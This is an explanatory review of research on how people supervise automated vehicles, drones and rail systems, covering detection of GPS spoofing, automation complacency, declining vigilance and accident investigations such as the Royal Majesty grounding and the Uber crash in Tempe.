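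Bogg and Birrell conclude in their abstract that people could handle temporary surges to nine cars "without significant performance degradation", but Coventry University said in its announcement that performance at nine "dropped considerably". Both could be true if scores fell but the fall was not statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell chose a sample of 24 for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect, so they would have missed an effect of that size one time in five, and smaller ones more often. It would be unwise to staff a control room on the assumption that nine cars are as safe as seven.

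The university suggests that three cars were too few to keep people occupied, which made them over-alert. A simpler possible explanation is that people with only three cars to watch can follow each stop for longer, and in this experiment people grew more doubtful the longer they watched a stationary car. Adding cars may have reduced needless interventions partly by leaving people less time to worry about each car. That would also leave them less time to notice a real problem that developed slowly.

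The optimum of five to seven cars applies when problems are frequent. Each car had a problem stop about every ten minutes, so a monitor with nine cars met one about every 67 seconds, and a monitor with three cars met one a little over every three minutes. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, and no trial lasted longer than 15 minutes. If problems were a hundred times rarer, a person might have the capacity to watch more cars but find it harder to stay attentive. According to Schwindt and colleagues, two firms assumed ten vehicles per employee, which is just above the range that Bogg and Birrell tested.

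### Checking a drone's position against its camera

An experiment on whether people can catch a false report must include false reports and independent evidence against them. Researchers at Duke University used GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. The operator's map shows a spoofed drone at the false position, while the drone's camera shows the ground it is actually flying over. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes the simulator that the Duke team built around this difference.

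Thirty-six people each flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They sent the drones to targets, counted road intersections in the camera view on arrival, and steered around hazard areas. Occasionally a drone under attack turned 30 to 60 degrees off its heading. Ten to 20 seconds later, a notification warned the operator that the drone might be under attack. The operator could then compare the camera view with the map and either take control and send the drone home or dismiss the warning. Each person received 15 notifications over the two missions, seven of them false.

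| | Operator decided it was an attack | Operator decided it was a false notification |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | 78% (correct) | 22% (miss) |
| **No attack** | 16% (needless override) | 84% (correct) |

These results are respectable, given that the participants had practised for 18 minutes and had no dedicated training in detecting attacks. However, the average operator would miss 1.8 of the eight real attacks and correctly dismiss 5.9 of the seven false notifications, so about 23% of dismissed notifications concerned a drone that really was under attack. Before the operator checked, the chance that a notification was real was 53%. The check is therefore useful, but a dismissal is far from proof that the drone is safe.

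If real attacks were rarer, most overrides would be unnecessary. For example, if only ten of 1,000 notifications were real and operators kept the same accuracy, they would send home about eight drones that were under attack and 158 that were not, and would miss about two attacks.

The 78% also describes only what happened after a warning. Every real attack in the experiment came with a notification naming the drone, so operators never had to notice an attack unprompted. The researchers deliberately left out sustained attention. For an unannounced attack, the chance of detection is the chance that the operator checks that drone in time, multiplied by the chance that the check succeeds. If an operator checked in one such case out of ten, and did so as well as these participants, the detection rate would be about 8%. The experiment does not show whether one in ten is realistic.

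Flying six drones instead of three did not significantly change the accuracy of these decisions, but the drones took much more damage from hazard areas (an average score of 31.4 with six drones and 9.6 with three). Operators apparently kept up with the notifications but neglected other work. People who spent longer on their checks were right less often (r = −0.375). Hard comparisons take longer and are easier to get wrong, so this correlation doesn't mean that hurrying improves a check. Those who spent more time counting intersections were also slightly worse at detecting attacks (r = −0.275).

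### Where a check can succeed

Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 position checks from the 36 participants. In 59.3% of the checks, participants compared the pattern of roads on the map with the roads in the camera view. They used changes in terrain, such as a coastline, in 23.7% and distinctive buildings in 17.0%. Checks by road pattern had the lowest error rate, 15.0%, compared with 20.4% for terrain and 19.3% for buildings. But participants chose their own cues and probably used roads where the roads were distinctive, so telling operators to always use roads might not reduce errors.

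In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) analyzed the order of operators' actions with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved stages, such as searching or deciding, from a sequence of visible actions. They found two dominant strategies for detecting an attack, but neither led to significantly more correct detections than the other.

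What the drone is flying over may matter more than the operator's method. A check can expose a false report only if the drone's true and reported positions look different on camera. Over open water they look the same, so even a careful operator cannot tell them apart. Elfar and colleagues built this into a planning method for attacks that push the drone off course gradually, which are harder to notice than a sudden turn.

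Their method treats the flight as a game between the drone and the attacker on a map divided into squares. The drone's software chooses moves using the position it calculates, and the attacker adds small deviations that the software cannot detect. At some point the operator checks the reported position, and the chance of catching a false one depends on how different the true and reported places look. To estimate that chance, the researchers asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of locations looked and trained a model on the ratings. A computer then searched for the best times to ask the operator to check, and for routes that avoided hazards and passed over places where a false position would be easy to recognise.

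In their example on a 10-by-10 grid, the chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew further without being checked. Against the worst possible attacker, the drone needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target. These figures come from a calculation, not from missions with real operators. The researchers also asked people to compare locations reachable on the safer route with those on the shortest route. One group found the safer route's locations harder to confuse with the target. The other group showed no clear preference and said they had not had time to look at both pictures, which suggests that a well-placed check helps little if the operator has to rush it.

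### False instruments with no warning

Pilots fly an aircraft themselves, but like remote supervisors, they read its position and speed from a display. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false readings, without any alarm, during three short flights in a simulated Cessna 172. On the first, false distances and headings drew them towards the wrong airport in Fort Myers. On the second, an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading that led to the parallel runway. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero soon after take-off from Daytona Beach.

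They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. At about 77 knots, the speed implied by the Tampa flight plan, an aircraft covers a nautical mile in that time. Even when they noticed that something was wrong, all 30 appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, not that the GPS signal was false. This mistake matters because a pilot who suspects one broken instrument may go on trusting others that depend on the same signal.

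Their assumption was fairly reasonable. In two of the three flights, the researchers falsified the indicated airspeed, which a real Cessna derives from air pressure, not GPS. GPS spoofing would not make the airspeed fall to zero, so a pilot who sees that happen while the engine runs normally should suspect the instrument. The experiment was too easy in one respect, because the simulator could not falsify the map on the second screen. On the Fort Myers flight, students could therefore discover the deception by comparing the two displays. A real attack would probably corrupt the map as well.

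Experience seemed to help. The seven beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, the 14 intermediate students 46.9 and the nine advanced students 42.0. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but they compare their result with a critical value of 7.71. The correct value for three groups and 30 people is about 3.35, which casts doubt on the whole calculation. They also found that experience was significantly associated with how well students handled the flights (p = 0.005), and that experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

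One analyst watched for signs of bias, such as starting an engine-failure procedure when the engine was fine. Signs of confirmation bias, a tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, were about equally common at every experience level. The researchers treat these observations as exploratory because nobody has validated the codes used to identify bias. If the pattern is real, a supervisor who has decided a sensor is faulty may keep finding support for that belief when the fault is elsewhere.

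### Suspicion with and without an alert

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied whether a warning came, which the drone and pilot experiments did not. In it, 32 Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions, some of which included a cyber-attack on the vehicle. A separate program called a sentinel could warn of an attack, but it sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm. The researchers measured how suspicious the officers became, how quickly they responded and how desirable their decisions were.

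False alarms did little harm. When the sentinel sounded without an attack, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. Officers became more suspicious when an alert accompanied an actual attack, but not when an alert came alone. Gay suggests in the doctoral dissertation *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* that an alert prompts people to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. On this account, the officers treated an alert as a reason to look rather than simply believing it, and usually decided correctly when they found nothing wrong.

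When an attack came without an alert, officers still grew more suspicious and looked for more information, so the sentinel's silence did not fully reassure them. But they took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. These percentages match 11 and 14 of 64 responses, which would mean two such missions per officer, so a few officers could have shifted them considerably.

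More suspicious officers performed worse overall, but suspicion may not have been the cause. Unannounced attacks were both harder to handle and more likely to arouse suspicion, which alone could explain the relationship. The link between suspicion and speed is also unclear. The article describes slower responses when officers grew suspicious without an alert, but the dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which, taken literally, would mean more suspicious officers were faster.

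The officers may have been unusually ready to doubt the sentinel when it gave no alert, because attacks were so common. If the researchers divided the eight missions evenly among the four combinations of attack and alert, half of the missions included an attack. The Duke participants faced eight real attacks in 36 minutes, and the student pilots faced false readings on every flight. People who have just seen several failures have good reason to expect another, but someone monitoring a vehicle remotely may see thousands of correct reports between failures. None of these sessions was long or quiet enough to reveal a vigilance decrement.

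An alert about an attack is a report that someone could falsify. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described experiments in which pilots received such alerts. The pilots found attack detection useful. However, one would still have ended the mission after the system responded to an attack, fearing that other parts of the attack had yet to take effect. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on call. A third worried that an attacker might target the monitoring system and lead the pilot into a harmful decision.

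## Why normal reports lead people to check less

Failures are much rarer in a mature service than in the experiments on believing and checking reports, so supervisors see long runs of normal reports, which can reduce checking in two ways. A supervisor may turn to other work because the vehicle has not needed attention. A supervisor with no other work may keep watching but notice less as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Researchers can separate the two by taking the other work away. If people then catch nearly every failure, they had been missing failures because they were looking elsewhere. If they still catch fewer and fewer, the decline comes from the difficulty of watching for long periods.

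### Other work competes for attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft steady and managed its fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored for system malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 in every 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

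People with the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it overlooked, and people with the varying routine detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures with either routine. They could evidently read the display and stay attentive for half an hour. The researchers inferred that people with other work and a constant routine had looked at the display less often, although they had counted detections and had not measured how often people looked.

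The 33% figure combines both constant rates, so it includes people whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions. They too seem to have stopped looking, although their routine was consistently poor. Even the better constant routine missed about two of every 16 malfunctions, which gave people far more reminders that it could fail than a good vehicle would.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once. About half of the people who had other tasks to do noticed the failure. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also used a single failure, which occurred during one of three sessions in which people flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. People were worse at detecting the failure when the system was more reliable, when the displays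 were harder to interpret, and when they had more experience with the system. Practice normally improves performance, but here it also gave people more time to get used to the system working without failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency arose when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. The dispatcher whom Schwindt and colleagues describe works under these conditions, talking to passengers and police while monitoring a fleet.

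Reports from working pilots are consistent with this. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from a US aviation reporting system. Pilots lost track of the situation mainly because they failed to monitor it, and the most frequent reason for that failure was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, a separate category, came up less often. Pilots may find it easier to remember a distraction than to recognise that they had trusted a system too much, so the ranking is only rough evidence about causes.

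### The first failure after a clean record

Many laboratory systems fail far more often than anyone would tolerate in a vehicle. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, so even the best was wrong one time in 20. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same group, tested a system closer to a mature service. In that study, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

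Of the participants, 34% identified the miss and 67% identified the false alarm. One explanation is that a false alarm draws attention to an item, which the person can then examine. A miss gives no such cue, so a person has to be looking at the right feed already. But a person can experience a first failure only once, so each participant gives one yes-or-no result for each kind of error. With 73 people, the true detection rate for the miss could plausibly be between about 24% and 46%. Each figure also depends on one event, and the missed item may have been harder to see.

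Trust in the automation fell among people who detected its failures and rose among those who did not. Eye-tracking showed that those who detected the failures had looked longer at the centre feed and returned to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of glances in the two minutes around it. That pattern may have been a result of detection rather than a cause, because the two minutes include the time after the failure, when someone who had just caught an error would naturally look around more.

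How the automation fails also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process, some with a computer aid. The aid was right for several trials in a row, and people who used it were faster and more accurate and had a lower workload. Then it failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

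When the advice disappeared, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute this larger drop to automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. They attribute the smaller effect of missing advice to complacency.

A silent failure can leave the person monitoring a taxi with no diagnosis or a wrong one. If the status panel goes blank, they at least know that a diagnosis is needed. The experiment suggests that a wrong diagnosis, such as "front camera: normal" while spray covers the lens, is more damaging, at least the first time it occurs.

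People sometimes keep using automation even after a failure they could notice. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. The proportion using it did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

### Watching gets worse with time

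Drivers of Level 2 cars can miss more hazards as a drive goes on, even though they have no fuel to manage and only have to watch the road, unlike the people in the second 1993 experiment, who missed very little under similar conditions. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) put people in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The participants looked at vehicles waiting at intersections and pressed a button when one had stopped in a dangerous position. The automation could not detect this hazard and gave no warning, so each hazard amounted to a silent failure. According to the news summary *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the 22 participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on and described the task as difficult and stressful.

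The same team then tested 60 drivers. Half saw a stopped vehicle every two seconds, and the rest saw one every four seconds. The vehicles alternated between the left and right of the road for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, it was at best about 88 percent. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second.

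Drivers also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, on a measure that separates this ability from how ready they were to press the button. Expecting fewer hazards may therefore not fully explain why they pressed it less. It could have contributed, since one vehicle in ten was dangerous during practice but only about one in 19 during the drive. False alarms also fell, which fits this explanation.

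Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think constant watching uses up attention faster than a person can recover it (overload), while others think the task is so dull that people disengage (underload). *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* starts from the underload idea that monotony and passive monitoring can reduce vigilance even when the work isn't hard. The cause matters in practice because it determines whether a supervisor needs less to do or more.

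The experiment with 60 drivers favours overload, though less clearly than its researchers concluded. Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster or from an unpredictable side. But their performance did not decline significantly more steeply over time in these harder conditions, as it should if overload causes the decline. With 15 people in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect this difference, so it leaves open why performance declines over time.

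The task also differed from most supervision. Drivers in the faster condition judged 1,200 vehicles in 40 minutes and could see each one in the fog for about a third of a second. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) had already found little overlap between the classic laboratory vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers used to study vigilance in driving.

These drivers saw each vehicle only briefly, which may help explain why their vigilance declined when that of the people in the 1993 experiment did not. Someone who looks away for half a second can miss a car that is visible for a third of a second, but would rarely miss an abnormal reading that stays on the display. If this explanation is right, a remote operator's declining vigilance should matter less for a taxi that stops and stays stopped than for one that briefly drifts out of its lane.

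In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads with the Level 2 system on and off, and measured their response times to an added detection task. Performance declined more over time with the automation on. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) later reported a similar result in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Slow responses to an added signal suggest that a driver has become less alert, but they do not show how many automation failures or real hazards the driver would miss.

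Supervising drones can require much less activity than any of these tasks. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, during which they needed to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half of the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, by returning to the screen at regular intervals.

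The second-best participant's result suggests that intermittent attention can be enough when the system requests input, as a Waymo car can. If a failure produces no request, catching it would depend on whether one of the operator's regular checks came in time.

### When checking is no longer worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove that a supervisor was complacent. Someone watching several displays must decide how often to look at each, and the best plan is to look rarely at a display that almost never shows a problem. Even someone who follows this plan perfectly will therefore miss some failures. By their argument, complacency means checking less often than the best plan requires, so a researcher has to work out that plan before calling anyone complacent.

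A simple calculation shows how the best plan can lead a supervisor to stop checking. Suppose a monitor knows nothing about a new taxi, and treats every possible fault rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n checks without finding a fault, the average of the rates, weighted by how well each fits this record, is

estimated fault rate = 1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The estimate is one half before the first check, 10% after eight uneventful checks and 1% after 98. If an undetected fault costs L, a check costs c, and a check prevents the whole loss when there is a fault, then checking pays as long as

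L / (n + 2) > c

Suppose a missed fault loses 300 units of value and each check uses 1 unit. After 297 uneventful checks, the estimated fault rate is 1/299, so another check is worth 300/299 units, slightly more than it uses. After 298 checks, the two amounts are equal, and another check has no net benefit. At one check a minute, the monitor would reach this point in about five hours. If the taxi has a fault in the sixth hour and nobody looks, an investigator may describe the monitor as complacent, even though the monitor followed a sensible rule.

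The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an undetected fault would cause a loss of 300,000, checking remains worthwhile for almost 300,000 uneventful checks, or about 208 days at one a minute around the clock. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strongest for routine problems such as a blocked pickup lane. It is a weak reason to stop watching for faults that could kill a passenger, unless the other vehicles on the screen pose equally serious risks and need the attention more.

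The formula also leaves out the value of the information gained from a check. A monitor who stops checking at 298 gets no further evidence and will never find out if the estimate was too low. The formula assumes a constant fault rate too, but a software update or a change of weather can make a long clean record almost irrelevant. For both reasons, a careful monitor would still make some checks beyond 298.

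Silent failures cause a more serious error because they let operators accumulate uneventful checks even when the taxi has faults. Suppose the taxi has a fault in one of every 100 intervals. A thorough check, which compares the camera view with the taxi's reported state, reveals every fault. A glance at the status light reveals only one fault in ten, because the light stays green for the other nine.

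| | Thorough check | Glance at the status light |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults expected in 298 intervals** | About 3 | About 3 |
| **Chance that all 298 checks are uneventful** | 5% | 74% |
| **Estimated fault rate if they are** | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| **True fault rate** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A monitor who checks thoroughly will probably find a fault long before reaching 298, and will keep checking. One who relies on the light has about a three in four chance of reaching 298 without seeing a fault, and will then estimate the fault rate at a third of its true value. That monitor would be right to stop glancing at the light, since each glance costs 1 and prevents an average loss of only 0.3. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the taxi needs no other kind of check, because a thorough check would still prevent an average loss of 3 and be worthwhile at any cost below that.

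People seem to count silent failures as successes. Foroughi and colleagues reported that in the near-perfect automation experiment, trust rose among participants who failed to notice the errors. Many silent failures probably do no harm at the time, so people don't see the losses that would correct this bias. A taxi with a dirty camera can complete dozens of trips before it encounters a hazard that the camera should have detected.

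### Whether "complacency" explains anything

In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made the more general objection that "complacency" only relabels a missed failure without explaining it. If the evidence that pilots were complacent is that they missed something, their complacency cannot also be the reason they missed it. Every missed failure appears to confirm such an explanation, so no observation could count against it.

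Some uses of "complacency" are open to this criticism. Investigators have, in hindsight, attributed accidents to it. Gawron notes that the US aviation reporting system defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. An outsider cannot directly observe any of this. The 1993 experiment is open to the same criticism, because the researchers took low detection as a sign that the constant routine had "induced" complacency.

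Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that such concepts are scientifically useful because researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to make predictions that could fail. The second 1993 experiment gives this reply some support. If people miss failures because other work takes their attention, they should stop missing them when that work is removed, and they did. Researchers could not have predicted this from a word that only restated the outcome. But the prediction comes from the idea that tasks compete for attention, and researchers could make it without mentioning complacency.

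Psychologists have also tried to measure complacency in advance, as a trait. Gawron describes a questionnaire of 20 statements about everyday automation, including one about whether cash machines save time. In a NASA study by Prinzel and colleagues, 40 students completed it before doing tasks similar to those of 1993. Students with high scores were worse at both monitoring the automation and the manual tracking task, which suggests they had not simply shifted their attention from the automation to the manual work. The scores correlated strongly with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs (r = 0.709), and with proneness to boredom (r = 0.596). The questionnaire may partly identify people who are inattentive in general.

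A better approach is to measure the checking itself. In a simulated control room, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) counted how many of the readings needed to verify a computer's diagnosis each person looked at. Someone who checks only three of five necessary readings has checked too little, even if the diagnosis is correct. This meets Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, because researchers can identify complacency before any failure occurs. It only partly meets Moray and Inagaki's, because checking every reading needed for certainty may not be worthwhile. To judge whether it is, researchers would also have to decide how much weight to give time and errors.

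Investigating a missed vehicle fault means asking how often the supervisor checked, what a check would have shown and what other work the supervisor had at the time. If the supervisor checked twice an hour while handling 30 passenger calls, that points to a staffing problem, whereas the word "complacent" suggests only a personal failing.

### Railway signallers at work

Almost all of these findings come from volunteers who used unfamiliar systems for a few hours. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) instead observed 21 British railway signallers who all had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets train routes according to the timetable. The system does not show which route it will set next. Signallers watch it and step in when it is about to make a poor choice or cannot do a task.

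The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, at eight workstations in four control centres, all between 4:30 and 6 p.m. Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. "Quiet time" meant anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring only** | 48% | 16–73% |
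| **Quiet time** | 22% | 4–66% |
| **Planning** | 11% | 3–23% |
| **Intervening** | 9% | 1–19% |
| **Communicating** | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers kept monitoring even though trains were running smoothly during most of the observations. Nobody left the desk for more than about three minutes, and the longest quiet period at a desk was 4 minutes 35 seconds. Sometimes signallers sat forward and followed the screens closely, for 13 seconds at a time on average, and sometimes they leaned back and watched for longer, averaging 27 seconds. They often intervened straight after leaning back, so they were still taking in information. Balfe and colleagues suggest that experts may save effort this way without losing track of the trains.

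The observer could not tell how much attention a signaller was paying while leaning back, and the paper gives totals for each session, not changes over the 90 minutes, so it does not test the vigilance decrement. It also cannot show whether the signallers checked enough, because the researchers did not set a standard for checking or record missed failures.

Laboratory work usually finds that people look less at systems they trust more. In *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, a master's thesis, people reported more trust in a simulated car that drove perfectly, and those with higher trust spent less time on monitoring glances. Balfe and colleagues tested the link between trust and checking by asking the signallers to rate 19 statements about the system, then comparing those who did a lot of each activity with those who did little at the same workstation. Signallers who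 rarely intervened trusted the system more, but those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little did not differ significantly on any statement.

The lack of an observed link with monitoring is weak evidence that none exists, because the comparison involved only eight signallers who monitored little and six who monitored a lot. Groups this small would reliably reveal only a very large difference. Still, a weak link would not be surprising. According to slides published by the National Academies, which cite a 2021 study, the correlation between trust and actual dependence on automation is often low, and one should not be used as a proxy for the other.

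The positive results also call for caution. Nineteen statements and three activities make 57 comparisons, and about three of these would reach significance by chance if there were no real differences. The researchers found nine, seven of them for intervening. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the nine are not independent, because people tend to answer similar statements in similar ways. Balfe and colleagues emphasise that signallers who intervened less said they understood the system better, while ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. They suggest that understanding may matter more in real work than reliability, which laboratory studies concentrate on. Another possible explanation is that all the signallers had experienced the same reliability for years, so it could not explain differences between them.

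The signallers agreed that the system worked well in normal conditions, and most thought it worked badly when trains were disrupted. They had learned this during ordinary shifts by watching it make choices they would not have made and correcting those choices. This gave them an advantage over a remote assistant for a fleet of driverless taxis, who gets little such practice if they only answer requests.

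## Cases where supervision failed in service

On roads and at sea, supervisors can miss a failure for several reasons. A display may show a false position or status, which the supervisor needs an independent source to check. The vehicle may raise no alert because its software has not recognised the danger. The supervisor may have stopped watching, often under working conditions that made this likely. Or vehicles may ask for help faster than the staff can answer. The cause matters because extra staff would not correct a false position, and a better alarm would not help a supervisor with forty unanswered requests. Accident investigators have often found more than one of these problems in the same event.

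### The Royal Majesty's false position

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997). Dead reckoning calculates a position from the last known one, using the ship's heading and speed. The calculation did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The following night the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. The grounding injured none of the 1,509 people on board, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

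The receiver did report the change. It chirped for about a second, like a wristwatch, and then showed the letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) in small type. The position on the same screen kept updating as usual. The officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them in the day and a half before the grounding.

The autopilot had a check that might have caught the error. According to an earlier NTSB letter (1995), it compared its own dead-reckoning position with the GPS position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same heading and speed, so they agreed while the ship drifted. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The receiver's makers had designed it in the 1980s as a stand-alone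 device, and may have assumed that a navigator would be looking at its screen.

The officers also plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. Every point fell close to the planned track because the autopilot was steering to keep the displayed position there. The plot therefore looked like a series of successful checks, although it could not have revealed the fault. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 and a half hours, an average of half a mile an hour. At that rate, the difference between the displayed position and a fully independent one would have exceeded the autopilot's 200-metre limit in about 13 minutes.

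The ship carried such a source, Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from land. It was working throughout, but the officers kept it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not routinely compare the two. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that a plot based on Loran-C gave the ship's true position after the grounding.

The officers had other evidence. On the evening of the grounding, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, but it was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain that he had. A lookout then reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report without acting on it.

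The chief officer's mistake is easier to excuse than the second officer's. He looked for outside evidence but accepted an echo in roughly the right place, and he had no reason to suspect that the ship was near another buoy. The second officer had evidence that something was wrong and explained it away, apparently because the GPS showed the ship on course.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system, the second officer's failure to act on several cues, the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, and flaws in the system's design and the procedures for using it. It also blamed inadequate international standards for training and for testing such systems. Better training might have led an officer to check the Loran-C, but an autopilot that detected the invalid-data mark could have raised an alarm within the first hour, regardless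 of how careful the officers were.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, who saw a false report, the safety operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, received almost no report. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo under computer control, struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

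The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed several times between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path into the car's lane.

The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second at this point so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car then began to slow and sounded an alert with about 0.2 seconds left, which is less than four metres of travel at 40 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

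The operator therefore had no useful warning, but she had a view of the road. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports the NTSB's findings that an interior camera showed her looking down for an extended period before the crash, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Uber's system relied on an attentive operator to notice whatever it missed, so the absence of an alert was not meant to indicate that the road was clear and gave her no good reason to look away.

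The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber's managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

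Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That would fix the software's failure to respond, but operators could still neglect their monitoring. An operator who looks at a phone while the old software is driving would probably do the same with the new software, and would still be responsible for noticing anyone it failed to recognise.

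The old software could perhaps have reported its uncertainty. Software that keeps changing an object's classification has not identified the object, and a warning about this several seconds earlier might have made the operator look up. But classifications may also change often on harmless drives. An engineer would have to count how often this happens to know whether such a warning would help or become another alarm that operators ignore.

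### Where Autopilot drivers look

Owners of partly automated cars have the same duty to watch the road as paid test operators, but no one supervises them. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where Tesla owners looked before and after switching off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on 290 occasions during ordinary trips.

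Before taking over, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving. They did not compensate with longer looks at the road in between. This fits the laboratory finding that people look less at automation that works steadily, and these drivers had no artificial second task.

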